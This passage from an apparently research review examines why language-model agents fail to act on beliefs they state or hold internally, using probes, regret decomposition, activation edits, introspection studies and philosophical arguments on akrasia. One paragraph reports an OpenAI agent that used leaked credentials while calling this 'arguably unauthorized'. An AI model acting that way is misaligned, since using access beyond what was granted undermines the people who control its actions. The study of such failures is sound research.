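Okcu and colleagues trained separate probes to predict the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Each probe took as input the activations for the last three tokens (words or pieces of words) of the prompt or of the reasoning, and gave a probability for each possible answer. They combined these probabilities into a single distribution over the 142 possible states of the task and treated it as an estimate of the model's belief.

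| What the probe predicted, in states left out of its training | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent had the key | 100.0% | 89.5% |
| Whether the door was open | 100.0% | 88.6% |
| Exact position | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Position to within one cell | 95.5% | 60.8% |

A random guess at the exact position would be right 2.6% of the time. The model's position was harder to read from its activations after reasoning, but this drop does not show that the model had lost track of its position. The last words of the reasoning mostly concern the answer, and the model still has access to the map, so the position may have been easier to find elsewhere in the activations.

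Judging a choice also requires some measure of what the agent wants. Okcu and colleagues inferred this from its moves, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. They gave each state a value g and assumed that the model is more likely to make moves that lead to states with higher values:

probability of move a = exp(g(state after a)) / sum of exp(g(state after b)) over all four moves b

They then adjusted the values until the formula predicted the model's actual moves as well as possible. The formula covers only the next move, so the values of the neighbouring cells have to reflect any longer plan.

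### Dividing regret into two parts

Given the agent's belief and a set of values, the loss from a bad move has two parts. Let Q(s, a) be the value of the state that follows when the agent makes move a in state s. The averages below weight each possible state by its probability under the agent's belief.

R = (highest average Q of any single move) − (average Q of the chosen move)

I = (average of the highest Q in each state) − (highest average Q of any single move)

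Okcu and colleagues call R the belief-action gap. It is the value the agent gives up by not making the best move under its own belief. I is the value of perfect information, the further gain the agent could expect if it learned the true state before choosing. The sum of R and I is the expected regret.

Suppose the agent gives state A a probability of 0.8 and state B a probability of 0.2. Moving left is worth 1 in A and 0 in B, while moving right is worth 0 in A and 1 in B. On average, then, moving left is worth 0.8 and moving right is worth 0.2. If the agent moves right, R is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. An agent that knew the state could always get 1, so I is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

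| Belief (A / B) | Move | R | I | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.2 | Left | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | Right | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | Right | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

R depends on the agent's belief, not on the truth. If the true state were B, moving right would turn out well, but R would still be 0.6 because the agent had no good reason to expect that.

### What changed after reasoning

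The average R across all decisions fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards, while the average I rose from 0.214 to 0.314. The same pattern held in two smaller sets of decisions.

| Decisions | R before | R after | I before | I after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,194 | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| 2,465 where every probe was correct | 0.514 | 0.288 | 0.163 | 0.266 |
| 762 in states left out of the probes' training | 0.316 | 0.199 | 0.384 | 0.472 |

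Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise. Reasoning probably improved the choices, but these figures are weaker evidence for that than they appear.

R can fall just because the estimated belief becomes vaguer. In the last two rows of the worked example, the agent moves right both times. When its belief changes from 0.8/0.2 to 0.6/0.4, R falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and I rises from 0.2 to 0.4, though its choice is no better. The experiment shows the same pattern, and the probes' estimates became much vaguer after reasoning. Calculating R from the true state, which the experimenters know, would remove this effect.

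The inferred values are another weak point. Before reasoning, they predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves, when random guessing among four moves would get 25%, so they are a poor standard for deciding whether the model acted against its preferences. Okcu and colleagues fitted a separate set of values after reasoning, which predicted 45.2% of moves. This better fit would also tend to lower R.

A comparison with a perfect planner partly avoids this problem. In a related grid with four rooms, the same method predicted 96.0% of the best moves but only 45.4% of the model's own, so the activations evidently contained enough information to work out good moves. But a planner's moves would be easier to predict anyway, because they are more regular than those of a language model with some randomness in its output.

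### When the choice settles

To find when the model settled on a move, Okcu and colleagues interrupted its reasoning at up to 80 points per decision and forced it to choose. They define commitment as the earliest point after which its choice never changed. Across 1,276 decisions, the median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning. The probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter.

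The model changed its preferred move six times on average before settling. Even when the final move already had a probability above 0.9, the preference changed at least once more in 9% of cases, so the model's commitment is clear only in hindsight. When the model reasoned for longer, it also took proportionally longer to settle.

In 753 decisions, the model also stated its conclusion in the text, typically 523 tokens after its preference had stabilised. Part of this delay comes from the definition, which counted a conclusion as stated only if the model mentioned no other move afterwards. Some of the later reasoning was also substantive. After commitment, the share of sentences working out a solution rose from 25% to 45%, while the share describing the map fell from 68% to 29%.

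The experimenters also asked the model six questions during its reasoning: whether there was a wall on each of its four sides, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. It answered 82.8% correctly before commitment and 83.0% afterwards. Its preferred move changed 682 times in these decisions, but in only 14 cases did any of the six answers switch between right and wrong at the same moment. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, all six answers stayed correct.

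The model's choices can therefore get worse without any new mistake about its immediate surroundings. However, the questions did not cover the route. A model may correctly believe that the cell above it is free but wrongly believe that the route to the key goes left. Moving left would then follow from that wrong belief.

### Three moves into a wall

The clearest failures involve no route planning. Okcu and colleagues examined three decisions in which the model tried to walk into a wall. When they asked it about the same map, it correctly reported each time that the direction it had chosen was blocked. Moving into a wall accomplishes nothing in this game, so a mistaken plan is a poor explanation for these choices.

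Three selected cases can't show how often this happens. The questions also came in separate calls to the model, and Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that a question like "is there a wall to your right?" can bring out information the model did not use in its original decision. A stronger example would be a model that wrote "right is blocked" in its own reasoning and then moved right.

### Replacing the reasoning and editing the activations

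Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the model's choice directly. They gave the model the map from one decision and the beginning of its reasoning from another, in which it had chosen a different move, and then forced it to choose. Across 396 such pairs, the move that matched the reasoning had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move that matched the map. The first tenth of the reasoning was enough to produce this effect.

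This shows that the text strongly affects the choice, but not that the model ignores its beliefs. The borrowed reasoning probably described the agent's position on the other map. A model that trusted this description would have a false belief about where it was, and its move might be sensible given that belief.

Adding a single sentence telling the model to double-check, and that its second-favourite move was the correct one, also often changed its choice. The model switched to that move every time if the move it would otherwise have made had a probability below 0.7 when the sentence was added, and 62.5% of the time if the probability was 0.95 or higher. A neutral sentence changed its preference in only 9.6% of cases.

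Editing the activations had much less effect. The experimenters edited them at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, where a probe could measure quite accurately how decided the model was. When they added a direction associated with a particular move, the model switched to that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction. Replacing all the activations for these tokens at one layer with those from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

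The first kind of intervention was stronger than the second. It replaced the model's reasoning up to that point, which could run to hundreds of words, while the second altered 12 tokens at one stage of processing and left the rest of the text in place. The probe measured how decided the model was, not which move it favoured, so there was no strong reason to expect edits at the same place to control the move. Editing the model's apparent belief about its position would have tested more directly whether its choices depend on that belief, but the experimenters did not do this. They caution that the failed edits don't show that the model ignored the information.

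### Games with known payoffs

All these measurements come from one small model on one fixed map, so they can't show how larger agents turn beliefs into actions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b and the larger Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B in strategic games. Its prompts state the payoffs, which also helps with the problem of inferred values. In the simplest game, the model and its opponent each choose A or B in every round. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability, which the model can estimate from earlier rounds.

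Sobotka and colleagues used a probe to estimate this probability from the model's activations, then calculated the best reply to that estimate. That reply would have had a higher payoff than the model's own play in about 95% of games. For Llama, acting on the belief decoded by the probe would have achieved 96% of the possible improvement.

This does not require guessing what the model values, but it is uncertain whether the decoded probability was the model's own belief. The opponent's habits are easy to estimate by counting its past moves. A simple predictor given only those moves did nearly as well as the probe, so the probe could have been doing some of the counting itself. The same pattern appeared when the experimenters asked the models what they expected the opponent to do. That is better evidence of a knowing-doing gap, though the models had to answer with a single letter and could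 not reason first. The larger R for gpt-oss-20b on the map also came from this condition.

Sobotka and colleagues edited models' beliefs directly and found that the beliefs influenced choices, but not reliably. When they shifted the activations towards a different estimate of the opponent, the model's play moved closer to how it would play against such an opponent in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In a version of poker, the same kind of edit had almost no effect on gpt-oss-20b.

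Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' choices much more, but it did not consistently raise their payoffs. This was partly because the models tended to favour one of the two letters regardless of its payoff, a bias unrelated to their beliefs about the opponent.

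## Five explanations tested against the cases

A robot that states its true colour and then picks the wrong cube may have guessed its colour. It may instead have known its colour but settled on it too late, or believed its prompt over the mirror. Its knowledge may have had too little influence on its choice, or its statement may have had nothing to do with the choice. The size of the gap between statement and choice does not show which explanation is right, and more than one may apply to the same agent.

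*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible explanations for a similar gap in social reasoning, where models can answer questions about other people's beliefs but fail to use the answers. The model may lack the ability, it may have the ability but not use it unprompted, or the beliefs it infers may have no connection to how it chooses an action. Agents add two complications. They may never finish a task, and their prompts may contradict what they see.

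### Only guesses

An agent may have no settled view of itself. On this account, it names a colour because the reply format requires one, names another later, and gets credit if either is right. If a robot guessed independently at each step among three equally likely colours, its chance of at least one correct statement in n steps would be 1 − (2/3)ⁿ, which is 56% after two steps and 98% after ten. Episodes with at least one correct statement should then be common even without a mirror, and longer episodes should be more likely to contain one.

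Claude Sonnet 4.6 fits the first prediction, since it named its true colour in 16 of 21 episodes in a room with no mirror. Self-descriptions in conversation may be just as unsettled. Contreras found that models ranked quite differently when asked about the same tendencies in a different format.

Guessing explains other mirror results less well. Gemini 2.5 Flash named its colour in three episodes without a mirror and 16 with one, so the reflection clearly mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro also named its colour in 16 episodes with the mirror, although its episodes lasted 24 steps on average and Flash's lasted 73. Flash's extra chances to guess made no visible difference. Guessing is an even poorer explanation for the terminal agent that Chen and colleagues tested, which identified the blocker in 54 of 64 tasks. An agent is unlikely to guess that only five of the eleven records ever existed.

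Researchers could test for guessing by stopping a robot just after it names a colour, making 20 copies of its state and asking each copy what colour it is. If all 20 answer green, the attribution is stable at that moment, and guessing doesn't explain why the robot picks the red cube immediately afterwards. If eight answer green, seven red and five blue, the original statement was probably a guess.

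### Knowing without committing

An agent may know the right answer and be ready to act on it, but never reach a final decision. If so, most of its failures should be unfinished tasks, and the choices it does make should match what it says about itself. Ministral 3 14B comes closest to this pattern, since nearly all its failures under the false prompt were unfinished episodes.

The terminal results also offer some support, because the harness search made the agent much more likely to stop properly after it recognised a blocker. If better stopping rules caused this change, the agent had lacked a way to get from recognising a blocker to deciding to stop.

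But agents that have to commit also fail. In the bandit game, the model must press a button every round, yet even when it had correctly calculated which button was right, it pressed that button only 24% of the time. The sales agents in the echoing study did not hesitate either, since 93% of their conversations ended in a transaction.

A forced choice would distinguish a failure to commit from a failure to use what the robot knows. After the robot stated its colour, the harness could place the robot beside the cubes and accept only the name of a cube as a reply. If the robot had only failed to commit, it should then pick the right cube about as often as it states its colour correctly. Asking the terminal agent to reconsider did not help it stop properly, but that was a weaker test because the agent did not have to decide.

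### Competing sources of identity

An agent can learn about itself from its system prompt, its camera, other agents' messages and the text it was trained on. If these sources disagree, its mistakes should match one of them. For example, a robot told that it is red should tend to pick the red cube rather than any other wrong cube. Removing a source should also change how the agent behaves.

Fraile Navarro's study of a personal assistant provides the best evidence, because the harness dropped the assistant's description from the prompt but left the conversation in place. When this happened, the agent usually became confused about who was who. The latest models that Variengien tested also could not name their own version without a system prompt. In the mirror room, when the prompt misstated the robots' colour, nearly all the colours they named before seeing the mirror were wrong. In the sales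 conversations, customers' agents began to talk like the sellers whose messages they were reading.

But competition between sources does not by itself produce an attribution-action gap. If the prompt overrides the mirror, the robot says it is red and picks the red cube, as Claude seems to have done. A gap appears only if the robot follows the mirror when it states its color and the prompt when it picks a cube, or changes its conclusion in between. This explanation therefore needs part of one of the others to account for the gap.

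Gaps also occur when nothing gives the model a false claim. With the plain mirror, Ministral stated its true colour in 12 more episodes than it succeeded in. The difference was 11 with the false prompt, so the false claim can't be causing Ministral's gap. The bandit game and the grid also contain nothing that contradicts the model's correct beliefs.

The mirror benchmark's logs may already contain a good test. Gemini 2.5 Flash selected eight wrong cubes under the false prompt. If the colour in the prompt was always one of the three cubes, a robot choosing at random between the two wrong cubes would match the prompt about four times, and would match it all eight times with probability 1/256. New runs could also state the false colour once at the start, instead of repeating it in every call as the current harness does. If the wrong choices became rarer, the repetition partly caused them.

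### Information that does not govern the choice

An agent may have the right fact when it acts, but something else, such as a habit or the goal of finishing the task, determines the action. In that case, the agent should answer correctly when asked about the fact just as it makes the wrong choice, and reminding it of the fact should not help much.

Wang's experiment closely matches the second prediction, since models failed just as often in their weak areas after receiving their own accuracy scores. The small-map agent matches the first prediction in three decisions, where it moved into a wall it could correctly report when asked. In the bandit game, the model's preference for familiar buttons overrode a calculation it had just written out.

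Agolli (2026) distinguishes three senses in which a system can have information about its own errors in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* Someone may be able to recover the information from the system's internal states, the system may use it to decide which conclusions to keep, or the system may be able to draw on it when judging whether those conclusions are justified. Agolli cites an experiment by Hadas Orgad and colleagues in which a probe distinguished a model's right answers from its wrong ones with a score of 0.85, where guessing would score 0.5. Asking the model whether its answer was right scored only 0.74. The same study found that a model can encode the correct answer and still consistently give a wrong one.

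A model's beliefs must have some effect on its actions, though the effect is too weak or too unreliable to prevent the failure. When Qwen3 235B reasoned first, it nearly always used the tools it had identified as necessary. When Sobotka and colleagues edited models' beliefs about an opponent, the models' play also tended to shift in the expected direction.

*Agentic Large Language Models* proposes a decisive experiment in which researchers edit a model's represented beliefs while it plays a game such as Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Hanabi players see everyone's cards except their own, so they have to reason about what the others know without being asked to. If an edit changed the model's answers about a belief but not its moves, the model would represent the belief without using it to choose those moves. An edit in the wrong place would also leave the moves unchanged, as may have happened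 on the small map, so the researchers would first have to show that their edit changes the answers. In the mirror room, they could similarly edit the model's represented body colour just before it chose a cube.

### Separate processes for report and action

An agent's self-report and its action may come from partly separate processes. The same network produces both, so the separation can't be complete, but different parts of the input or stages of processing could influence one more than the other. The self-report would then be a plausible description of the agent that doesn't cause its action. If so, researchers should be able to change either one without changing the other.

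Something like the first of these happened on Chen and colleagues' held-out retail tasks, where the selected harness made the agent much better at judging which tasks were feasible but no better at handling the blocked ones. Agents' behavior also diverged from their self-descriptions in Fraile Navarro's follow-up sessions, where the agents went back to chatting normally but almost never identified themselves as Paul.

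There is also good evidence that a statement can change an action. Shekkizhar and colleagues reduced echoing to 9% by making each reply begin with the agent's role, although the format itself may have contributed. On the small map, an agent given the reasoning from another decision usually made the move from that decision. Separate processes are therefore a more plausible explanation when the statement comes after the action, as in the mirror robots' replies, or in a separate query.

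### Whether self-reports draw on internal states

Research on introspection tests whether a model's reports about itself depend on its internal states at all. The best-known method is concept injection. Researchers find the pattern of activations associated with a concept, add it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) found that models could sometimes detect and name the injected concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best, but according to Agolli, the success rate under the most favourable conditions was only about 20%. Lindsey concludes that the models have some functional awareness of their internal states, but that it is highly unreliable.

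A model can register an injection and still deny it. *Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters denied any injection while its internal activations contained clear signs of detection, which faded in the final layers. After the model received accurate information about how introspection in AI might work, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only a 0.6% increase in false positives. It also became better at identifying which of nine concepts was present, as the information its answers carried about the concept rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would give about 3.17 bits. This is the reverse of the mirror robots' problem, because the model's internal processing contained a fact that its report left out.

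A model's correct reports about itself may also have simpler explanations than introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that in a test of introspection, the answer must not be available from the input, and the task must require the model to represent its own representations, so that doing the task well is not enough to pass. For example, a model that reports low confidence in its answer to an obscure question may only be reacting to the question's obscurity, which anyone could see.

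Singh and colleagues re-examined two kinds of experiment in this light. In one, models had to predict labels derived from their own hidden states, and classifiers given only the input did just as well. In the other, models had to detect tampering with their internal states, but they could not reliably distinguish tampering from changes to the input. They may have detected an anomaly without identifying its source.

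Song, Lederman and colleagues define introspection more strictly in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. They say a model introspects only if it learns about its internal state by a more reliable process than an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They asked models about their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is. A model might infer a high temperature from its erratic sentences, but another reader could do the same. They found that models can meet a looser definition of introspection this way and still fail the stricter one.

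*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) reproduced a year of injection experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that do not involve introspection. Models' view of themselves as AI complicates the tests, because it may lead them to deny having mental states whatever they detect. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that such factors generally undermine the case for introspection but do not settle the matter. The most promising models are closed and only their developers can examine them fully, so Shiller wants researchers with that access to show that these models differ from the open ones.

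### Accurate reports and their causes

*Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026) argues that accuracy alone cannot show that a model's reports depend on its hidden state. For any model whose reports do, one can construct another mechanism that reads only the prompt and gives the same reports equally often. An experimenter can't distinguish the two by collecting reports, but can by changing the hidden state, because only the first model's reports will then change.

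The paper also describes an experiment on three small open models. The experimenters recorded how each model answered questions while they steered its activations towards joy, anger, fear or calm. They then turned the steering off and asked the model how it would answer if steered towards, for example, joy. In some runs, they showed it four example answers produced under a different emotion. They scored the model's report by how much more its wording overlapped with the wrong emotion's answer than with the right one's, so a positive score means the report was closer to the wrong emotion.

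| Evidence in the prompt | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
| Four examples from the wrong emotion | +0.030 | +0.044 | +0.114 |

The examples pulled all three models towards the wrong emotion, but not very far. Answers the models gave while steered towards the right emotion scored between −0.75 and −0.96. In a separate version with a structured reply, having the model correctly label the emotion the examples came from brought the scores close to zero.

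This experiment is better evidence about competing sources than about introspection. The model was not being steered when it answered, so it had no altered state to observe and could only make a prediction. But the general argument about mechanisms does not depend on this experiment, and it also applies to agents.

A mirror robot can report its body colour correctly by looking at a picture, since the colour is not an internal state of the model. Weak introspection is therefore no reason to dismiss "I am green" as an invention. The important question is whether the visual information behind that statement also influences the robot's choice of cube. The introspection results are more relevant to an agent's explanation of why it chose the red cube, or to its estimate of its own chance of success.

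### Believing what one judges unjustified

Philosophers use "akrasia" for acting against one's own better judgement. Agolli applies a related idea, epistemic akrasia, to AI agents. An agent is epistemically akratic if it believes something while believing that its present evidence does not justify that belief.

In Agolli's main example, an agent reads a software library's code and correctly concludes that an attacker could exploit one of the library's functions. A highly reliable evaluator warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but finds no specific error. The part of the agent that assesses its reasoning accepts the warning, yet the agent keeps its conclusion.

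Philosophers disagree about what such an agent should do. On one view, the warning defeats the agent's justification, so the agent should give up the conclusion. Otherwise, it might dismiss every warning by appealing to the same reasoning that the warning calls into question. Michael Titelbaum instead holds that when a warning is misleading, the agent should give up its negative judgement. On a third view, the code can justify the conclusion while the warning justifies the doubt, and the agent can rationally have both.

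There is also a practical argument for giving way. If warnings are usually right and the agent can't tell which ones are wrong, it will do better on average by obeying them all. Agolli replies with an example in which the agent can partly tell. Of 1,000 conclusions that received a warning, 100 rest on sound reasoning and 900 do not. Keeping a sound conclusion earns a point, keeping an unsound one loses one, and dropping either scores nothing. An internal signal is present in 95 of the sound cases and 45 of the unsound ones, but the agent can't use it when assessing itself.

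| Policy | Sound conclusions kept | Unsound conclusions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop every conclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep every conclusion | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keep a conclusion if the signal is present | 95 | 45 | 50 |
| The same, but drop it if the self-assessment objects | 38 | 1 | 37 |

The self-assessment uses a different cue and is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. But it rejects 101 of the 140 conclusions that the agent would keep, and 57 of those rejections are wrong. An assessment that is usually right can therefore be wrong in most of the cases where it disagrees with the agent. Its rejections are still somewhat useful, because 44 of the 101 rejected conclusions are unsound, compared with one of the 39 it approves, so the agent should check the rejected conclusions before reporting them.

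The numbers are invented, and the last policy would be best if keeping an unsound conclusion were harmful enough. Agolli also acknowledges that no study has yet found such a signal in a model. Researchers have looked for signs that an answer is correct, but the argument depends on a signal that the reasoning was sound, and bad reasoning can produce a correct answer.

The example shows that a conflict alone isn't enough to tell which side is at fault. Agolli contrasts the security agent with an auditor that concludes an invoice was paid twice because two entries share an identifier, though identifiers in that ledger are not unique. The auditor rightly judges its conclusion unsupported but keeps it anyway. It should drop the conclusion, while the security agent should correct its self-assessment. Training either agent only to remove the conflict could spoil the better side. Similarly, a developer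 could close an attribution-action gap by making an agent's statements about itself worse.

### One agent in conflict or two outputs

A sceptic can object that none of this involves an agent at odds with itself, because a language model may write "the function can be exploited" in response to one prompt and "my analysis does not justify that conclusion" in response to another just because the prompts differ. Agolli agrees that the two outputs alone would be no reason to attribute akrasia. The first would count as a belief only if the agent later used it as a premise and acted on it, and the second would count as a judgement only if it affected how the agent qualified its report or whether it asked for a check.

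Agolli proposes a test called a double dissociation, which requires two interventions.

- Change the internal signal and keep the evaluator's warning and track record the same. The agent should change which conclusions it keeps, while its self-assessment stays the same.
- Change the evaluator's track record and keep the signal the same. The self-assessment should change, while the agent goes on keeping the conclusions for which the signal is strong.

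If both results occurred, each state would have its own grounds and would persist while the other changed, which is hard to explain as a single attitude expressed inconsistently. The second result would be weaker evidence than the first, because a strong signal may make the agent so certain that nothing about the evaluator could change its judgment. Testing cases with a moderate signal as well would help.

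Agolli also replies that the practical argument holds even if the sceptic is right. A system made of two conflicting processes still has to resolve the conflict, and always letting one process overrule the other can discard useful information.

For the agents described so far, the sceptic's description seems safer. Most of the mismatches are between an action and an answer to a separate query, as in the tool study, the retail tasks and the questions about walls. The OpenAI agent that called its use of leaked credentials "arguably unauthorized" is a better candidate for real conflict, because the judgement appears in the same reasoning that led to the action. But the agent may have given more weight to its goal, and nobody intervened on either state. Even a real conflict here would be ordinary akrasia, which is between judgement and action, whereas Agolli's definition concerns two beliefs.

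Experimenters could test for a double dissociation in the mirror benchmark by changing the robot's body colour in some runs and the colour named in the prompt in others. If the robot's statements followed only its body colour and its choices followed only the prompt, its statements and choices would depend on different information.

### When more reasoning helps

Letting a model reason before it acts has had very different effects in different cases.

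| Case | Measure | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that require tools (Qwen3 235B) | Right judgements minus right actions | 42.6 points | 2.0 points |
| Tasks that require no tool (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Right judgements minus right actions | 8.6 points | 33.7 points |
| Small map (gpt-oss-20b) | Estimated loss from acting against its beliefs | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Sales conversations (average across models) | Conversations with echoing | 37.7% | 32.8% |

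These measures are not equivalent, and the echoing rate does not measure a gap. The fall on the map may partly reflect vaguer estimates of the model's beliefs, and the extra tool calls in the second row may have been sensible checks.

Reasoning doesn't always help, even when a task requires tools. Li and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which judged correctly but acted wrongly on 45.5% of these tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2, run without reasoning, did so on 18.7%. R1 is older and differs in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning raised the rate. But a model can evidently reason at length and still fail to call a tool it has judged necessary.

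On tasks that required tools for only some parts, reasoning changed the kind of mistake Claude Sonnet 4.5 made. The share of tasks where it got both the judgement and the action wrong fell from 92% without reasoning to 50% with it, but the share where it got both right rose by only nine percentage points. Mismatches between the two rose by 33 points, mostly because the model acted correctly after judging wrongly.

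If agents were only guessing, reasoning should help wherever it lets them work out the answer. That could apply to the map case, but not to echoing, because the agent's role was already in its prompt. A failure to commit predicts little about any of these cases, since the agents usually did act. Separate processes could explain why reasoning improved Claude's judgements about tools while its actions got worse, but Qwen's large improvement would then be surprising.

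The pattern makes more sense if information affects an action mainly when the agent has written it down shortly beforehand. A model reasoning about a task that requires a tool will probably write that it needs the tool just before it has to call it, and a model reasoning about a route describes the map just before it moves. But the sales agents' reasoning seldom mentioned their role, so extra reasoning gave them more text about the deal and few reminders of whom they represented. Competing sources would make this worse, because every message from the seller was another example of how a seller talks. The same explanation would account for why a short statement of the role was followed by far less echoing than any amount of free reasoning.

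This account was devised after the results were known, and it doesn't explain Wang's models as well, since they failed just as often with their scores in the prompt. They may have needed to apply the scores to the question in their own words. One could test the account by having the sales agents restate their role in their private reasoning while keeping their visible replies in the ordinary format. A control group would restate something irrelevant, such as the date. If only the agents that restated their role echoed less, the content of the reasoning would matter more than its amount.

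### The cases compared

In the table below, "support" means a result favours an explanation, and "conflict" means a result counts against it. "Both" means a case contains evidence on each side, and "no evidence" means the case did not test the explanation. A case conflicts with the competing sources explanation if the gap appeared when there was no rival claim to cause it.

| Case | Only guesses | No commitment | Competing sources | Information without control | Separate processes |
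|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with no mirror | Support | Conflict | No evidence | Conflict | No evidence |
| Ministral 3 14B under the false prompt | Conflict | Support | Conflict | No evidence | No evidence |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash under the false prompt | Conflict | Both | Support | Support | No evidence |
| Echoing in sales conversations | No evidence | Conflict | Support | Support | Conflict |
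| Paul, the personal assistant | Conflict | No evidence | Support | No evidence | Support |
| Blocked terminal and retail tasks | Conflict | Both | No evidence | Support | Support |
| Judging whether a task needs tools | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | Support | Both |
| Models told their weak subjects | Conflict | No evidence | Conflict | Support | No evidence |
| Bandit game | Conflict | Conflict | Conflict | Support | No evidence |
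| Small map | Conflict | Conflict | Conflict | Support | Both |
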